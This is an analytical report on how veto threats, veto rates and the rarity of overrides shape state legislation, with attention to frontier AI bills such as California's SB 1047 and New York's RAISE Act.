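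To check whether reporters were too quick to call vetoes certain, Gilmour also looked at 86 fairly controversial bills from the same Congresses that became law. Reporters had described none of these as a sure veto, and only one had passed while still under a veto threat.

Gilmour's conclusion that presidents rarely bluff goes too far, because a successful bluff would not appear as a bluff in his data. In Matthews's model, the legislature softens the bill in response to a threat, so the president no longer has a reason to threaten it by final passage. Cameron and colleagues found partial concessions, which we would expect if some threats were bluffs, although they don't prove it. The two sets of results are compatible if early threats are mostly opening positions and threats that still stand at final passage reliably predict vetoes.

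The uncertainty model has trouble explaining the 47 doomed bills. It can explain why Congress would pass a bill with a 75 percent chance of a veto, but not one that is certain to be vetoed. *Where do vetoes come from* (2015), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, raises the same objection using President Obama's veto of a bill to approve the Keystone oil pipeline. His threat had left almost no doubt that he would veto it, and an override was unlikely.

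Gilmour was testing a view he had already defended in a 1995 book, and he classified the bills himself. But others have also found problems with the bargaining models. Martin (2012), in *Testing Theories of Congressional—Presidential Interaction with Veto Override Rates*, argued that any theory of vetoes should also predict the override votes that follow them. Using votes from 1973 to 2008, he found only weak support for two leading theories and for a modified version of the full-information model. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that Martin's tests were flawed because different models describe different situations, and researchers must identify the situation before testing a model. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the models harder to refute.

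### Provoking a veto on purpose

A *blame-game veto* is one that lawmakers provoke to make the executive look out of step with voters. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) models how this happens. In the model, Congress knows exactly what the president will sign, but voters are uncertain. Congress wants voters to think the president is extreme, so it sometimes passes a bill it knows the president will veto, even though both sides would have preferred a compromise to the status quo.

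Suppose that in the earlier example the governor is the extreme type, at 0.25, and voters want a stricter law than either type does. Legislators could get a law at 0.5. If they provoke a veto, they get 0, and voters learn that the governor is at 0.25. If voters had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the governor was extreme, their average estimate of the governor's position was 0.53, so the veto lowers it by 0.28. Provoking the veto is worthwhile only if legislators value each point of that drop at least as much as about 1.8 points of policy. If voters had been 80 percent sure that the governor was extreme, the drop would be only 0.07, and legislators would have to value each point of it about four times as highly.

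Legislators give up a better law by provoking a veto if the governor also worries about looking extreme, because such a governor would sign something a little stricter than 0.5 to avoid it. Cameron and McCarty's version of the model therefore requires legislators to care more about appearances, relative to policy, than the executive does. But if legislators cared too much about appearances, they would try to provoke a moderate into a veto too, and voters would have no reason to draw conclusions from it.

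Blame-game vetoes should be most common when an election is near and voters think the executive's views are closer to their own than they really are. The legislature must also want the executive to look bad, which is most plausible when different parties control the two branches. One party controlled both branches in California, New York and Illinois when the main frontier AI bills passed. A faction of the governor's own party could still provoke a veto to make the governor look bad, but Gilmour's figures come entirely from periods of divided control and probably overstate how often this happens when one party controls both branches.

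Gilmour counted 28 of the 47 foreseen vetoes as plausible blame-game cases, on issues such as the minimum wage, family leave, abortion and tax cuts. He thinks many of the rest were not, including several spending bills that Republicans wanted President Clinton to sign in 1995. Cameron had found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992, but he used stricter criteria, requiring a prominent veto shortly before a presidential election and a hopeless attempt to override it.

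Haggling can be hard to tell from the blame game. Legislators may provoke a veto for show, add small concessions to seem reasonable, and then pass a modest bill to claim some credit. Gilmour examined 12 cases from Eisenhower to Clinton in which a president vetoed two bills on much the same subject. In seven, observers foresaw both vetoes, and in four there was some doubt. In the remaining case, the president vetoed the first bill after supporting it.

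### Whether a veto costs the executive support

Groseclose and McCarty tested their theory on presidents' approval ratings from 1956 to 1992. Approval fell by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill, roughly twice the effect of a one-point fall in GDP.

Public support for carrying out veto threats varies widely. *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs* (Rice and Kernell, 2019) collected 36 poll questions from 1947 to 2015 that asked whether the president should carry out a threat to veto a particular bill. On average 39 percent said yes and 48 percent said no, but at least half favored the veto in nine of the questions, all from the Clinton years. In the 15 polls that recorded party, support averaged 54 percent among the president's own party, 43 percent among independents and 29 percent in the opposing party. These polls measure opinion before a veto, not the damage afterward,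 so they don't contradict the two-point fall. But much of the opposition came from people who already disliked the president, so the fall may matter less at the next election than it seems to.

Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues (2016), in *By All Means*, question whether a veto carries any fixed political penalty. In their survey experiments, people were more willing to accept a veto when told that a larger share of the public backed the president's position. In polls from the Clinton, Bush and Obama years, the change in approval after a president used the powers of the office similarly depended on how popular the president's position was.

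Voters may also blame lawmakers for provoking a veto. *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?* (Williamson and Sievert 2024) reports a survey experiment in which people, whatever their party, were more likely to blame Congress for a bill's failure if they learned that Congress had passed it knowing the president would veto it. A blame-game veto therefore works best when voters hear about the veto but not the earlier warning, which is less likely when the governor threatens the veto early and in public.

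### Bills passed to send a message

The blame game doesn't explain recent Congresses' override attempts well. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, found that 34 of the 62 failed attempts to override presidents' vetoes from 1975 to 2018 fell short by more than 10 percent of the votes required. Legislators who were bargaining seriously would try an override only when the vote was likely to be close.

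House Republicans in Congress also voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of President Obama's health care law, though neither the Senate nor Obama would have agreed. One failed bill might show voters that the other side is to blame, but it is unclear what they would learn from dozens more.

Cameron and Gibson suggest that these bills are aimed at a party's most committed supporters, who help decide which candidates get money, volunteers and nominations. Those supporters want to know whether their representative would work hard for the cause if a real opportunity came. Anyone can promise that, but repeatedly passing a doomed bill takes time and effort, and a legislator who cared only about staying in office might not bother. Cameron and Gibson call this virtue signaling. They sketch the theory without a formal proof, and they note that it also allows an outcome in which nobody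 makes the effort and voters reelect everyone anyway.

Lawmakers can have both motives at once. Democrats in Congress passed a family leave bill shortly before the 1992 election, although President George H. W. Bush had publicly opposed it and they couldn't override his veto. The veto made him look bad to voters who wanted family leave, and passing the bill also showed that Democrats would enact it if they won. They did so in 1993, once they held the presidency.

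The contents of a second bill help distinguish these motives from real bargaining. A legislature that is bargaining makes concessions, so passing the same text again suggests that it is sending a message and doesn't expect a signature. Small concessions are ambiguous because they could be for show.

Message bills may make later laws worse. Cameron and Gibson point to members of Congress who spent years preparing tax and health legislation before it had any chance of passing. They suspect that message bills take time away from such work, so the legislature may not have a good bill ready when an executive willing to sign one takes office.

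## How often do governors veto, and under what conditions?

US governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills that legislatures sent them in the 2025 and 2026 sessions, according to MultiState. Rates vary widely by state. The governors of California and New York veto about one bill in seven, and Colorado's vetoes fewer than one in thirty. Wisconsin's governor vetoed almost a third in one recent session. Under the bargaining models, vetoes should be most common where the governor and the legislature disagree, and most of the evidence fits. But California and New York, two of the three states with frontier AI laws, have high veto rates even though one party controls both the governorship and the legislature in each.

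### The record of presidents

Cameron reports a 2 percent veto rate for presidents from 1945 to 1992, based on 434 vetoes. An average like this mostly describes minor bills. In one week of June 1947, President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important labor laws of the century, and a bill to help the legal guardian of one child, and the two vetoes count equally. Most of the 304 vetoes in Grover Cleveland's first term blocked benefits for individual veterans who didn't qualify for them.

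The veto rate was higher for important bills, and as high as 20 percent for very important bills under divided government. Since 1950, presidents have averaged about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress when their party controlled both chambers and more than 12 under divided government, excluding pocket vetoes and vetoes of bills that benefit one named person.

Cameron finds that the opposition's share of House seats explains much of this variation. When the president's party holds the House, the president vetoes about five or six bills per Congress, however large the majority. The number rises to about 7.5 when the opposition reaches half the seats, and by about one more for each further percentage point. A president facing an opposition with 60 percent of the House would therefore veto 17 or 18 bills.

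This fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which the distance between ideal points matters and seat shares have no direct role. Cameron reports that ideological distance explains veto counts very poorly. He thinks this may be because the model leaves out how committees and party leaders decide which bills come to a vote. The evidence is also thin, since there had been only 32 postwar Congresses when he wrote. He suggests that scholars get more data from the states.

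### What makes a governor veto more

Klarner and Karch (2008) studied vetoes in 48 states from 1971 to 2002, up to 1,536 combinations of state and year, in *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* Scholars of the presidency had proposed two explanations for vetoes. One emphasizes the officeholder's personality, background and strategy, and the other emphasizes conditions any officeholder would face, such as a strong opposition party or an approaching election.

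Klarner and Karch found strong evidence that political conditions affect how often governors veto, and less evidence that governors' personal traits do. Governors vetoed more when an override required more votes and when the opposing party controlled the legislature. The electoral cycle also made a difference. Of the personal traits tested, which included gender and time in office, only past service in the state legislature made a difference, and governors who had served there vetoed somewhat less.

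The effect of the override threshold fits the bargaining model, in which a governor who expects to lose an override fight is better off signing. But Herzik and Wiggins concluded in 1989 that neither governors' backgrounds nor their institutions explained vetoes convincingly, and that researchers should look at the politics of each state.

A study of all vetoes together also has the problem Cameron describes, that the many minor bills obscure the important ones. Klarner and Karch show that governors in similar positions veto at similar rates, but not that they would make the same decision on a particular bill. The individual governor could matter much more on a new subject like frontier AI, where party is a weak guide to a governor's views.

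Kousser and Phillips, who seem to disagree with Klarner and Karch about formal powers, found that a governor's success usually depends more on political circumstances than on powers the state constitution grants. Nolette (2013) explains in *Gubernatorial Power and the Nationalization of State Politics*, a review of their book, that one of the strongest influences is whether the legislature is full-time. Part-time legislators have other jobs to return to and don't have time for repeated negotiation, which gives the governor more bargaining power, especially on the budget.

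But the two studies measure different things. Kousser and Phillips examine whether governors get their own proposals enacted, where a veto is little help, while Klarner and Karch measure how often governors reject other people's bills, where the override threshold matters directly.

The effect of the electoral cycle is harder to see in individual governors. McCarty's honeymoon model predicts few vetoes early in a term, and Cameron reports that the timing of presidents' vetoes supports it. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis vetoed 15 bills in his first four years and 39 in his last four, according to the yearly counts in The Journal's *Gov. Polis vetoes 11 bills, a personal record* (2025) and the 2026 total. That fits both a honeymoon and the idea that a governor who can't run again has less reason to avoid conflict with the legislature. In California, however, Newsom's veto rate was highest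 in his first year.

### Share of what?

MultiState's June 2026 ranking puts Colorado first, with a veto rate of 7.98 percent, followed by California at 3.31 percent, Wisconsin at 2.95 percent and New York at 1.22 percent. MultiState doesn't say in the ranking what these are percentages of, and the order of the states depends on which total is used.

The percentages in the ranking must be shares of all bills introduced, of which governors vetoed about 0.4 percent nationally. Governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills that reached them, and only Colorado's figure in the ranking is higher. If the ranking counted only bills that reached governors, Colorado would have to pull the national average up to 4.4 percent by itself, but it sends its governor only a few hundred of the nearly 19,000 such bills nationwide, far too few to do so.

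A veto rate calculated as a share of bills introduced depends heavily on how many of those bills the legislature passes. Legislatures nationwide passed 9.7 percent of the bills introduced, but Colorado's passed 72 percent. Where legislators introduce thousands of bills that never pass, the governor will appear to veto rarely, even if the governor rejects a large share of the bills that do pass.

Colorado's figure also appears to be wrong. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills* (2026) reports that legislators introduced 626 bills in 2026 and passed 449, and that Polis vetoed 12. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) also gives 12 vetoes. Twelve vetoes is 1.9 percent of the bills introduced and 2.7 percent of those passed. A rate of 7.98 percent would require about 50 vetoes, nearly as many as Polis issued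 in eight years. With the corrected figure, Colorado drops to third in MultiState's ranking, behind California and Wisconsin.

Vetoes as a share of bills passed are a better measure of how governors act on the bills they receive. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist and law teacher who keeps statistics on the California legislature, reports in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025) that Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills he received from 2019 to 2025, or 14 percent. In New York, City & State's *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) counted 140 vetoes among the 856 bills passed in 2025. Wisconsin's figures come from the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, as reported by Isthmus.

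| State and period | Party control | Vetoes as a share of bills passed | MultiState's rate, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2021–22 | Divided | 32% | 2.95% |
| New York, 2025 | Democratic | 16.4% | 1.22% |
| California, 2025 | Democratic | 13.4% | 3.31% |
| Colorado, 2026 | Democratic | 2.7% | 7.98% |
| All states, 2025–26 | Mixed | 4.4% | 0.4% |

On this measure Colorado, which MultiState ranks first, is below the national average, and New York's governor vetoes at a higher rate than California's.

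The veto rate also varies within a year. In 2024, Newsom vetoed about 18 percent of the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned at the end of August, compared with 16 percent for the whole year (CalMatters, 2024). Those late bills made up most of the year's total and accounted for 183 of its 189 vetoes, including the veto of SB 1047. Almost all of the few hundred or so bills he had decided earlier became law.

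### Do one-party states really veto more?

States with divided control were more than twice as likely to make the top ten in MultiState's veto ranking as *trifectas*, in which one party holds the governorship and both chambers. Four of the roughly 11 divided states in 2026 made the top ten, compared with six of the roughly 39 trifectas. MultiState concludes that governors veto more when their own party controls the legislature, because six of its top ten states are trifectas, but most states are trifectas.

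Comparisons within a single state also suggest that governors veto more when the other party controls the legislature. Wisconsin's governors have historically vetoed an average of 3.7 percent of the bills passed, but Tony Evers, a Democrat facing a Republican legislature, vetoed 32 percent in 2021–22. In California, figures in Capitol Weekly's *Schwarzenegger vetoing at a higher rate than two predecessors* work out to a veto rate of about 22 percent for Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican with a Democratic legislature. Newsom's rate is 14 percent.

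Schwarzenegger's vetoes also followed party lines. He rejected 29 percent of Assembly Democrats' bills and 3 percent of Assembly Republicans'. The breakdown in Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025) implies that Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed about 15 percent of Democrats' bills in 2025 and 8 percent of Republicans'. In 2024 the rates were close, at about 17 and 19 percent. Newsom probably isn't favoring Republicans, since their bills need Democratic votes to reach him, which screens out most of the ones he would dislike.

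Similarly, the four states with the most vetoes of election bills in 2023 all had divided governments, according to Ballotpedia. The governors of Nevada and Louisiana vetoed 17 and 12 percent of the election bills introduced in their states, far above MultiState's averages for all bills. Arizona's governor also vetoed more than 10 percent, while MultiState gives Arizona a rate of only 0.46 percent for all bills. Elections are an especially partisan subject, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 0.46 percent figure too.

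"Divided government" also covers two different situations. If the opposition controls both chambers, it can keep passing bills the governor opposes. If the chambers are split, each party can stop the other's bills before they reach the governor, who then has less to veto. Colorado has had both. According to a Denver Gazette editorial, Bill Owens, a Republican, vetoed 149 bills, including 47 in 2005, when Democrats controlled the legislature. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, vetoed only 17 bills in eight years, and for the last part of that time Republicans held the Senate and Democrats the House.

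Polis vetoed 55 bills in eight years, about three times as many as Hickenlooper, although his party controlled both chambers throughout. A trifecta can therefore produce more vetoes than a split legislature, because more controversial bills pass. This may be part of what MultiState noticed.

### Why California and New York still stand out

Party control doesn't explain why governors in two Democratic states veto bills at three to four times the national rate. Several other explanations are possible, but no one has tested them properly.

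Between 2019 and 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a larger share of bills in years when California's legislature sent him more than 1,000. His veto rate was between 14.5 and 16.5 percent in those four years, and between 7.9 and 13.4 percent in the other three. A legislature that passes more bills may be examining each one less carefully, or leaving it to the governor to reject some. But seven years is a small sample, and the two years with the fewest bills were 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted the legislature's work.

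Many of California's vetoes also have more to do with money than ideology. In 2025 Newsom vetoed four bills by Anna Caballero, a Democratic state senator, for nearly the same reason each time. All four offered tax breaks or grants, for purposes such as hydrogen fuel and removing carbon dioxide from the air. He signed ten of her other bills, according to CalMatters. A governor has good reason to reject such bills even when they come from legislators of the same party, who have little responsibility for balancing the budget and so have good reason to pass them. These vetoes are weak evidence of how a governor will treat a frontier AI bill, because such a bill costs the state almost nothing.

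Governors may also veto more often when the legislature is full-time. Legislators who work year-round can pass a new version of a vetoed bill, and the haggling model predicts more vetoes when bargaining is likely to continue after the first one. California and New York fit this prediction, as does Colorado, whose legislature adjourns in May and whose governor vetoes few bills. But California and New York also pass far more bills than Colorado, so comparing these three states can't separate the effect of a full-time legislature from the effect of volume.

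Disagreement within the governing party is the explanation most relevant to AI legislation. In Colorado, for example, Democratic Governor Jared Polis opened the 2026 session by telling legislators to focus on issues where they agreed with him or face a veto, according to Axios' *How Colorado Gov. Jared Polis shaped his final legislative session* (2026). Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats. They still sent him 12 bills that he vetoed, including several that would have regulated the technology industry.

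Here the one-line model works reasonably well, because it doesn't depend on party labels. A Democratic governor who worries about driving companies away may be further from Democratic legislators on business regulation than current law is. Because the same governor and legislators agree on most other bills, Colorado's overall veto rate of 2.7 percent is compatible with a much higher rate on bills about technology companies.

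### Vetoes that legislators could foresee

Legislators in one-party states may also pass bills they expect the governor to veto. Gilmour concluded that this practice explains presidential vetoes far better than uncertainty about the president's position. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on governors, but bills reintroduced after a veto provide a rough check, since legislators already know the governor's objections.

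In California, Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before (Stocktonia 2025), about 5 percent of that year's vetoes. Legislators can also foresee a bill's first veto if the governor has threatened it, so 5 percent is a minimum for the share of vetoes they could have expected.

Legislatures sometimes pass bills they expect the governor to veto, even when one party controls both branches. Hochul vetoed the Grieving Families Act, which would let relatives sue for emotional harm after a wrongful death, four years in a row. The sponsors had changed it in earlier years to address some of her objections, but not enough to satisfy her. In 2025 they made no further changes, so the fourth veto was expected. The earlier rounds look like bargaining, but passing the bill unchanged in 2025 looks more like a message to supporters.

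For the second year in a row, Colorado Governor Polis vetoed a bill requiring human drivers in self-driving commercial vehicles. Legislators had refused his office's offer to accept a narrower rule covering oversized vehicles, school buses and trucks with hazardous cargo, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Because Polis was about to leave office, they may have preferred to keep the full bill for his successor. A legislature that expects a friendlier governor soon loses little by provoking a veto, whatever the current governor's party.

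New York's count is also hard to interpret because vetoes and signatures don't always show whether the governor and legislature agreed. In December 2025, Hochul and legislators agreed on changes to a bill allowing medical aid in dying. They planned for her to veto the original bill and sign a new version passed by the legislature. The official count would record a veto, although the two sides had reached a deal. More often, a bill is counted as signed even when the governor objected to the version that passed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after proposing to replace almost all of its text, and City & State's tally includes it among the 713 bills she signed in 2025.

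## Why are governors' vetoes almost never overridden?

Legislators in California and New York almost never override a veto, even of a bill that nearly all of them supported. Their reluctance affects what AI bills contain as well as whether they survive. In the bargaining model, the prospect of an override can push a bill closer to what the legislature wants, but only if the governor believes legislators would override a veto.

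### How rare overrides are

Sources date California's last veto override to either 1979 or 1980, depending on whether they count budget items. According to Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, legislators last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979, and in February 1980 they restored a spending item that Governor Jerry Brown had struck out. The July 1979 override was the second in 11 days. One of the two bills gave state employees a retroactive pay raise, and the other restricted the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. Micheli counts only five overrides of bill vetoes between 1957 and 1979.

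By October 2021, California's governors had issued another 8,710 vetoes and legislators had overturned none of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021). Newsom's vetoes from 2022 through 2025 bring the total to more than 9,300.

Wisconsin's legislature, which also needs a two-thirds vote, last overrode a veto in 1985, according to *The Veto Override Process in Wisconsin* (Champagne and Kasper, 2025). It overrode 17 of 245 bill vetoes (7 percent) in the nineteenth century and 66 of 1,425 (about 5 percent) in the twentieth. A third of these overrides came in two sessions, 1862 and 1943–44. California's overrides were also clustered, with four in the eight months to spring 1980, when a poor economy and Brown's absences to run for president had soured his relations with legislators.

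Overrides are more common in some other states. MultiState found in a preliminary count from June 2026 that nine states had overridden at least one veto in the 2025 and 2026 sessions. California, New York and Colorado were not among them. About a fifth of the states were still in session then, so the final number could be higher.

### Where overrides succeed

Kentucky's Republican legislators overrode almost every veto by Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, in those sessions. They need only a simple majority to override a veto. Kansas requires a two-thirds vote, but Republicans there have enough seats to reach it. They overrode about two-thirds of the vetoes by Governor Laura Kelly, also a Democrat.

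Wisconsin also had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor in 2021–22, when Governor Evers vetoed a record 126 bills and legislators overrode none of them. The most likely explanation is that Republicans controlled both chambers but didn't hold two-thirds of the seats in both. Two of the usual explanations don't apply. Republicans had no party loyalty to Evers, and their leaders couldn't prevent override votes simply by leaving vetoes off the agenda. Every two years the legislature holds a special period for reviewing vetoes, and any it hasn't yet taken up go on the calendar automatically.

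Kentucky, Kansas and Wisconsin suggest that an override usually requires the governor's opponents to hold enough seats in the legislature to reach the threshold. The American Prospect (2023) points out that California Democrats won two-thirds of the legislature in 2012. That is enough seats for an override, but every governor since then has also been a Democrat.

The two-thirds threshold alone can't explain why California's legislature almost never overrides vetoes. Of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds of the vote, according to CalMatters. If the same members had voted the same way again, they would have overridden nine out of ten of his vetoes.

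No state has enacted a frontier AI safety law by overriding a veto. Governors signed three of the four main bills, and legislators never held an override vote on the fourth, SB 1047. MultiState's figures combine bills on all subjects, so they don't show whether any of the overrides in the nine states concerned other kinds of AI bills. Kentucky and Kansas are the most likely places for one, because governors there can't count on a veto of an AI bill surviving.

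### Loyalty to the governor's party

Legislators usually don't want to embarrass a governor of their own party. In the 1980s, Democrats tried to restore $32 million that Republican Governor George Deukmejian had cut from teacher and education programs, but Republicans united behind him and blocked the override, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Attack Fails to Override Budget Vetoes*. Republicans were in the minority, but blocking an override took only a little over a third of the votes in one chamber.

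A Democratic governor now has far more allies. In October 2024, Democrats held 62 of the 80 Assembly seats and 31 of the 40 Senate seats. If no Republican voted for an override, nine Assembly Democrats or five Democratic senators could have defeated it by siding with Newsom. Republican votes could make up for some of these defections, but Democrats may not want to join the other party in defeating their own governor. In January 2012, Republican Senator Sam Blakeslee tried and failed to override Governor Brown's veto of a bill meant to keep state parks open (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto*, 2012).

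Even when the two parties share power, getting both chambers to override a veto is hard. In 1994 the California Senate voted 27 to 12, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, to override Republican Governor Pete Wilson's veto of a Democratic senator's bill on deporting felons from the state's prisons. The Assembly declined to override it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*.

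### What a governor can do to other bills

A legislator who votes to override one veto still needs the governor's signature on other bills. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that governors who lose an override fight tend to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted against them. He also said that when one party has a large majority, a member who defies the governor is easy to replace.

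This threat has some force because legislators usually have more to lose than to gain by defying the governor. In 2025, Newsom signed 794 bills and vetoed 123, so the average legislator had more than six bills signed for every one vetoed. On January 16, 2026, the California Senate's agenda included 49 of its own bills that Newsom had vetoed, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026). They came from 23 of the 40 senators. If those senators had agreed to support one another's overrides, they would have needed only four more votes in the Senate. But each would have risked later bills to revive ones that Newsom had already vetoed.

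Cooperating with the governor doesn't protect a legislator from vetoes either. Senator Anna Caballero chairs the committee that, Stocktonia reported, kills hundreds of bills each year, often at the request of the governor's administration. Newsom vetoed seven of her bills in 2025, more than he vetoed from any other legislator.

California's last overrides are evidence against Schnur's prediction. Brown didn't retaliate by vetoing more bills. In 1981 and 1982 he vetoed fewer than any other governor in the state's modern history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018). This is only one case, and Brown was unusually weak at the time, but it suggests that an override could make a governor more careful about vetoing the next bill. The whole legislature would share that benefit, while any retaliation would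 fall on the members who led the override, which could be enough to stop anyone from leading one.

### Vetoes after the legislature has gone home

Most of California's vetoes come after legislators have left the capital. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, four weeks after the legislature adjourned. California's two-year sessions end on November 30 of even-numbered years, after which legislators can no longer override that year's vetoes. Capitol Weekly notes that the chance to reconsider the 2026 vetoes ended with the session. To override the veto of SB 1047, legislators would have had to return during an election campaign, or just after it, to vote against their own governor.

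But timing can't be the whole reason, because legislators have plenty of time to reconsider vetoes from odd-numbered years. The vetoed bills are on the agenda when they return in January, as the 49 Senate bills were in 2026, but by MultiState's June count legislators had not overridden any vetoes. Wisconsin's review period has not produced an override in decades either, and Virginia, which reconvenes its legislature to deal with returned bills, is not among MultiState's nine states.

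### Leaders who don't schedule a vote

Legislative leaders can prevent an override by not holding a vote. After Brown vetoed more than 130 bills in 2015, Kevin de León, the Democratic leader of the California Senate, ruled out any override votes that year, according to CapRadio's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?*. In 2024, the leaders of both chambers declined to tell CalMatters when they would consider an override.

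John Pérez, a former Assembly Speaker who tried twice to override vetoes, blamed a lack of political will. He also said that term limits had shifted power to the governor, and called the override a "legislative muscle" that can weaken without use, according to NSPR's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* (2015). Term-limited members have little time to see an override succeed, and no current legislator was there for the last one.

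Legislators could change this, since they choose their leaders and write their own rules. In Wisconsin, courts leave the override procedure almost entirely to the legislature. In 1943 the state's supreme court upheld an override supported by fewer than two-thirds of the Assembly members in the room. The Assembly's official record listed some of those present as absent, because each had agreed not to vote to balance an absent colleague on the other side. A legislature determined to override can evidently find a way, so California's inaction looks more like a choice.

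The custom of not overriding vetoes may also discourage legislators from trying. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, told CalMatters that "veto overrides just don't happen" in the Capitol and that people try to settle disagreements beforehand. He was talking about another of his bills, which would have licensed the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. Newsom vetoed it after it passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. The California Pharmacists Association called for an override, arguing that starting again would waste legislators' time. Wiener thought legislators should be willing to override vetoes now and then, but he didn't call for an override of this one. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member, said legislators might be able to use an override only so many times and should save it for issues such as public safety.

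California's custom matches the case in the worked example where nobody expects an override and the bill ends up at 0.6 instead of 0.8.

### Votes that might not survive an override

Voting for a bill is easy when the governor is likely to veto it. Thad Kousser, who cowrote *The Power of American Governors*, told CalMatters that legislators may be happy to let the governor veto a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. Some legislators who voted for those 170 popular bills might therefore not vote to override the governor.

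Legislators can also change their recorded votes after they learn the result. On August 28, 2024, the day SB 1047 passed the Assembly, members voted on a water bill, AB 828. Three members then switched from "Aye" to "Not Voting", which left the final count at 53 to 17, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The bill passed either way, but the changes reduced its support from 56 votes to 53, one short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

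Something similar may explain the two vote counts for SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 votes in favor, the minimum an ordinary bill needs to pass the Assembly, and nine against. The final record has 48 and 16. If members added the other votes afterward, seven of the 48 supporters joined only once the bill had enough votes to pass, and they might not have been willing to lead a fight with Newsom.

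### SB 1047 was six votes short

Overriding Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had approved the final version 30 to 9, three votes more than an override required. The Assembly had passed it 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Even if everyone who voted for the bill had also voted to override, supporters would have needed six more votes in the Assembly.

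The 15 Assembly members who did not vote on SB 1047 were decisive. The bill won 75 percent of the votes cast, well over two-thirds, but California counts the whole membership, and 48 is only 60 percent of 80. The gap between the two counts is usually small. Declining to vote has the same effect as voting no, without putting a member on record against the bill. At least 14 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats did not vote for it.

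Sixty percent would have been just enough in Illinois, where an override takes three-fifths of each chamber. Under that rule, Newsom would have had to consider a possible override with the same votes.

Senate support for SB 1047 had also weakened. The Senate first voted for the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final version had two fewer supporters and eight more opponents, although the Senate could still have met the override threshold.

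In 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers. It also had enough votes to override a veto in the Senate but not in the Assembly. The Assembly had already softened the bill, for example by removing workers' rights to sue and to appeal a system's decisions.

| Bill Newsom vetoed | Assembly votes for (54 needed) | Senate votes for (27 needed) |
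|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, frontier AI safety (2024) | 48 | 30 |
| SB 7, automated decisions at work (2025) | 45 | 28 |
| SB 5, taxes on protected farmland (2025) | 67 | 33 |
| Wiener's drug-price bill (2024) | 70 | 38 |

The last two bills passed with more votes than an override requires, but legislators didn't override those vetoes either. So even if SB 1047 had won another six votes in the Assembly, an override would have been unlikely.

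### A near-unanimous AI bill in New York

New York's legislature passed an AI bill almost unanimously in 2026, and Hochul vetoed it on November 20. The bill would have required companies that run generative AI systems to display a clear warning that the output may be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including them, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

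Hochul said that she supported AI safeguards but that the bill went too far. It would have covered artistic and other expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, and she thought this might violate federal free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had argued against the bill on constitutional grounds, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her.

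After the veto, Assembly member Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, told Campbell that he had already worked with the industry on flexible wording and hoped for a compromise with the governor's office in 2027. Campbell does not mention an override attempt. Legislators elected in November take office in January, so the legislature that passed the bill had only about six weeks left to return and override the veto.

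Vanel may also prefer a compromise. He wants some form of disclosure, and Hochul says she objects to the bill's reach. If they can agree on a narrower requirement, he gets most of what he wanted without a fight that could damage his other bills. Legislators who pass a bill nearly unanimously may not care enough about it to override the governor, and many may have supported this one because it seemed harmless.

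### Does the threshold matter if nobody uses it?

The override threshold could affect a bill even if legislators never vote to override. The best evidence on this is the budget study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that the gap between the governor's request and the enacted budget was $20 to $33 per resident smaller in states that require more than a simple majority to override a veto. They analyzed 1,162 combinations of state and year and accounted for differences such as the state's economy, whether one party controlled the government, how professional the legislature was, and the previous year's gap.

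The difference of $20 to $33 is only about 1 to 2.5 percent of a typical budget in those years, but it is substantial because governors and legislatures weren't usually far apart. Among some groups of states that require a three-fifths vote to override, the average gap was between $48 and $83.

The result held up when McGrath and colleagues looked only at years when the governor wanted to spend less than the legislature did, and when they allowed for the possibility that governors choose their requests strategically. The estimated effect was about the same whether or not one party controlled the government, which is some reason to expect it in one-party states like California and New York too.

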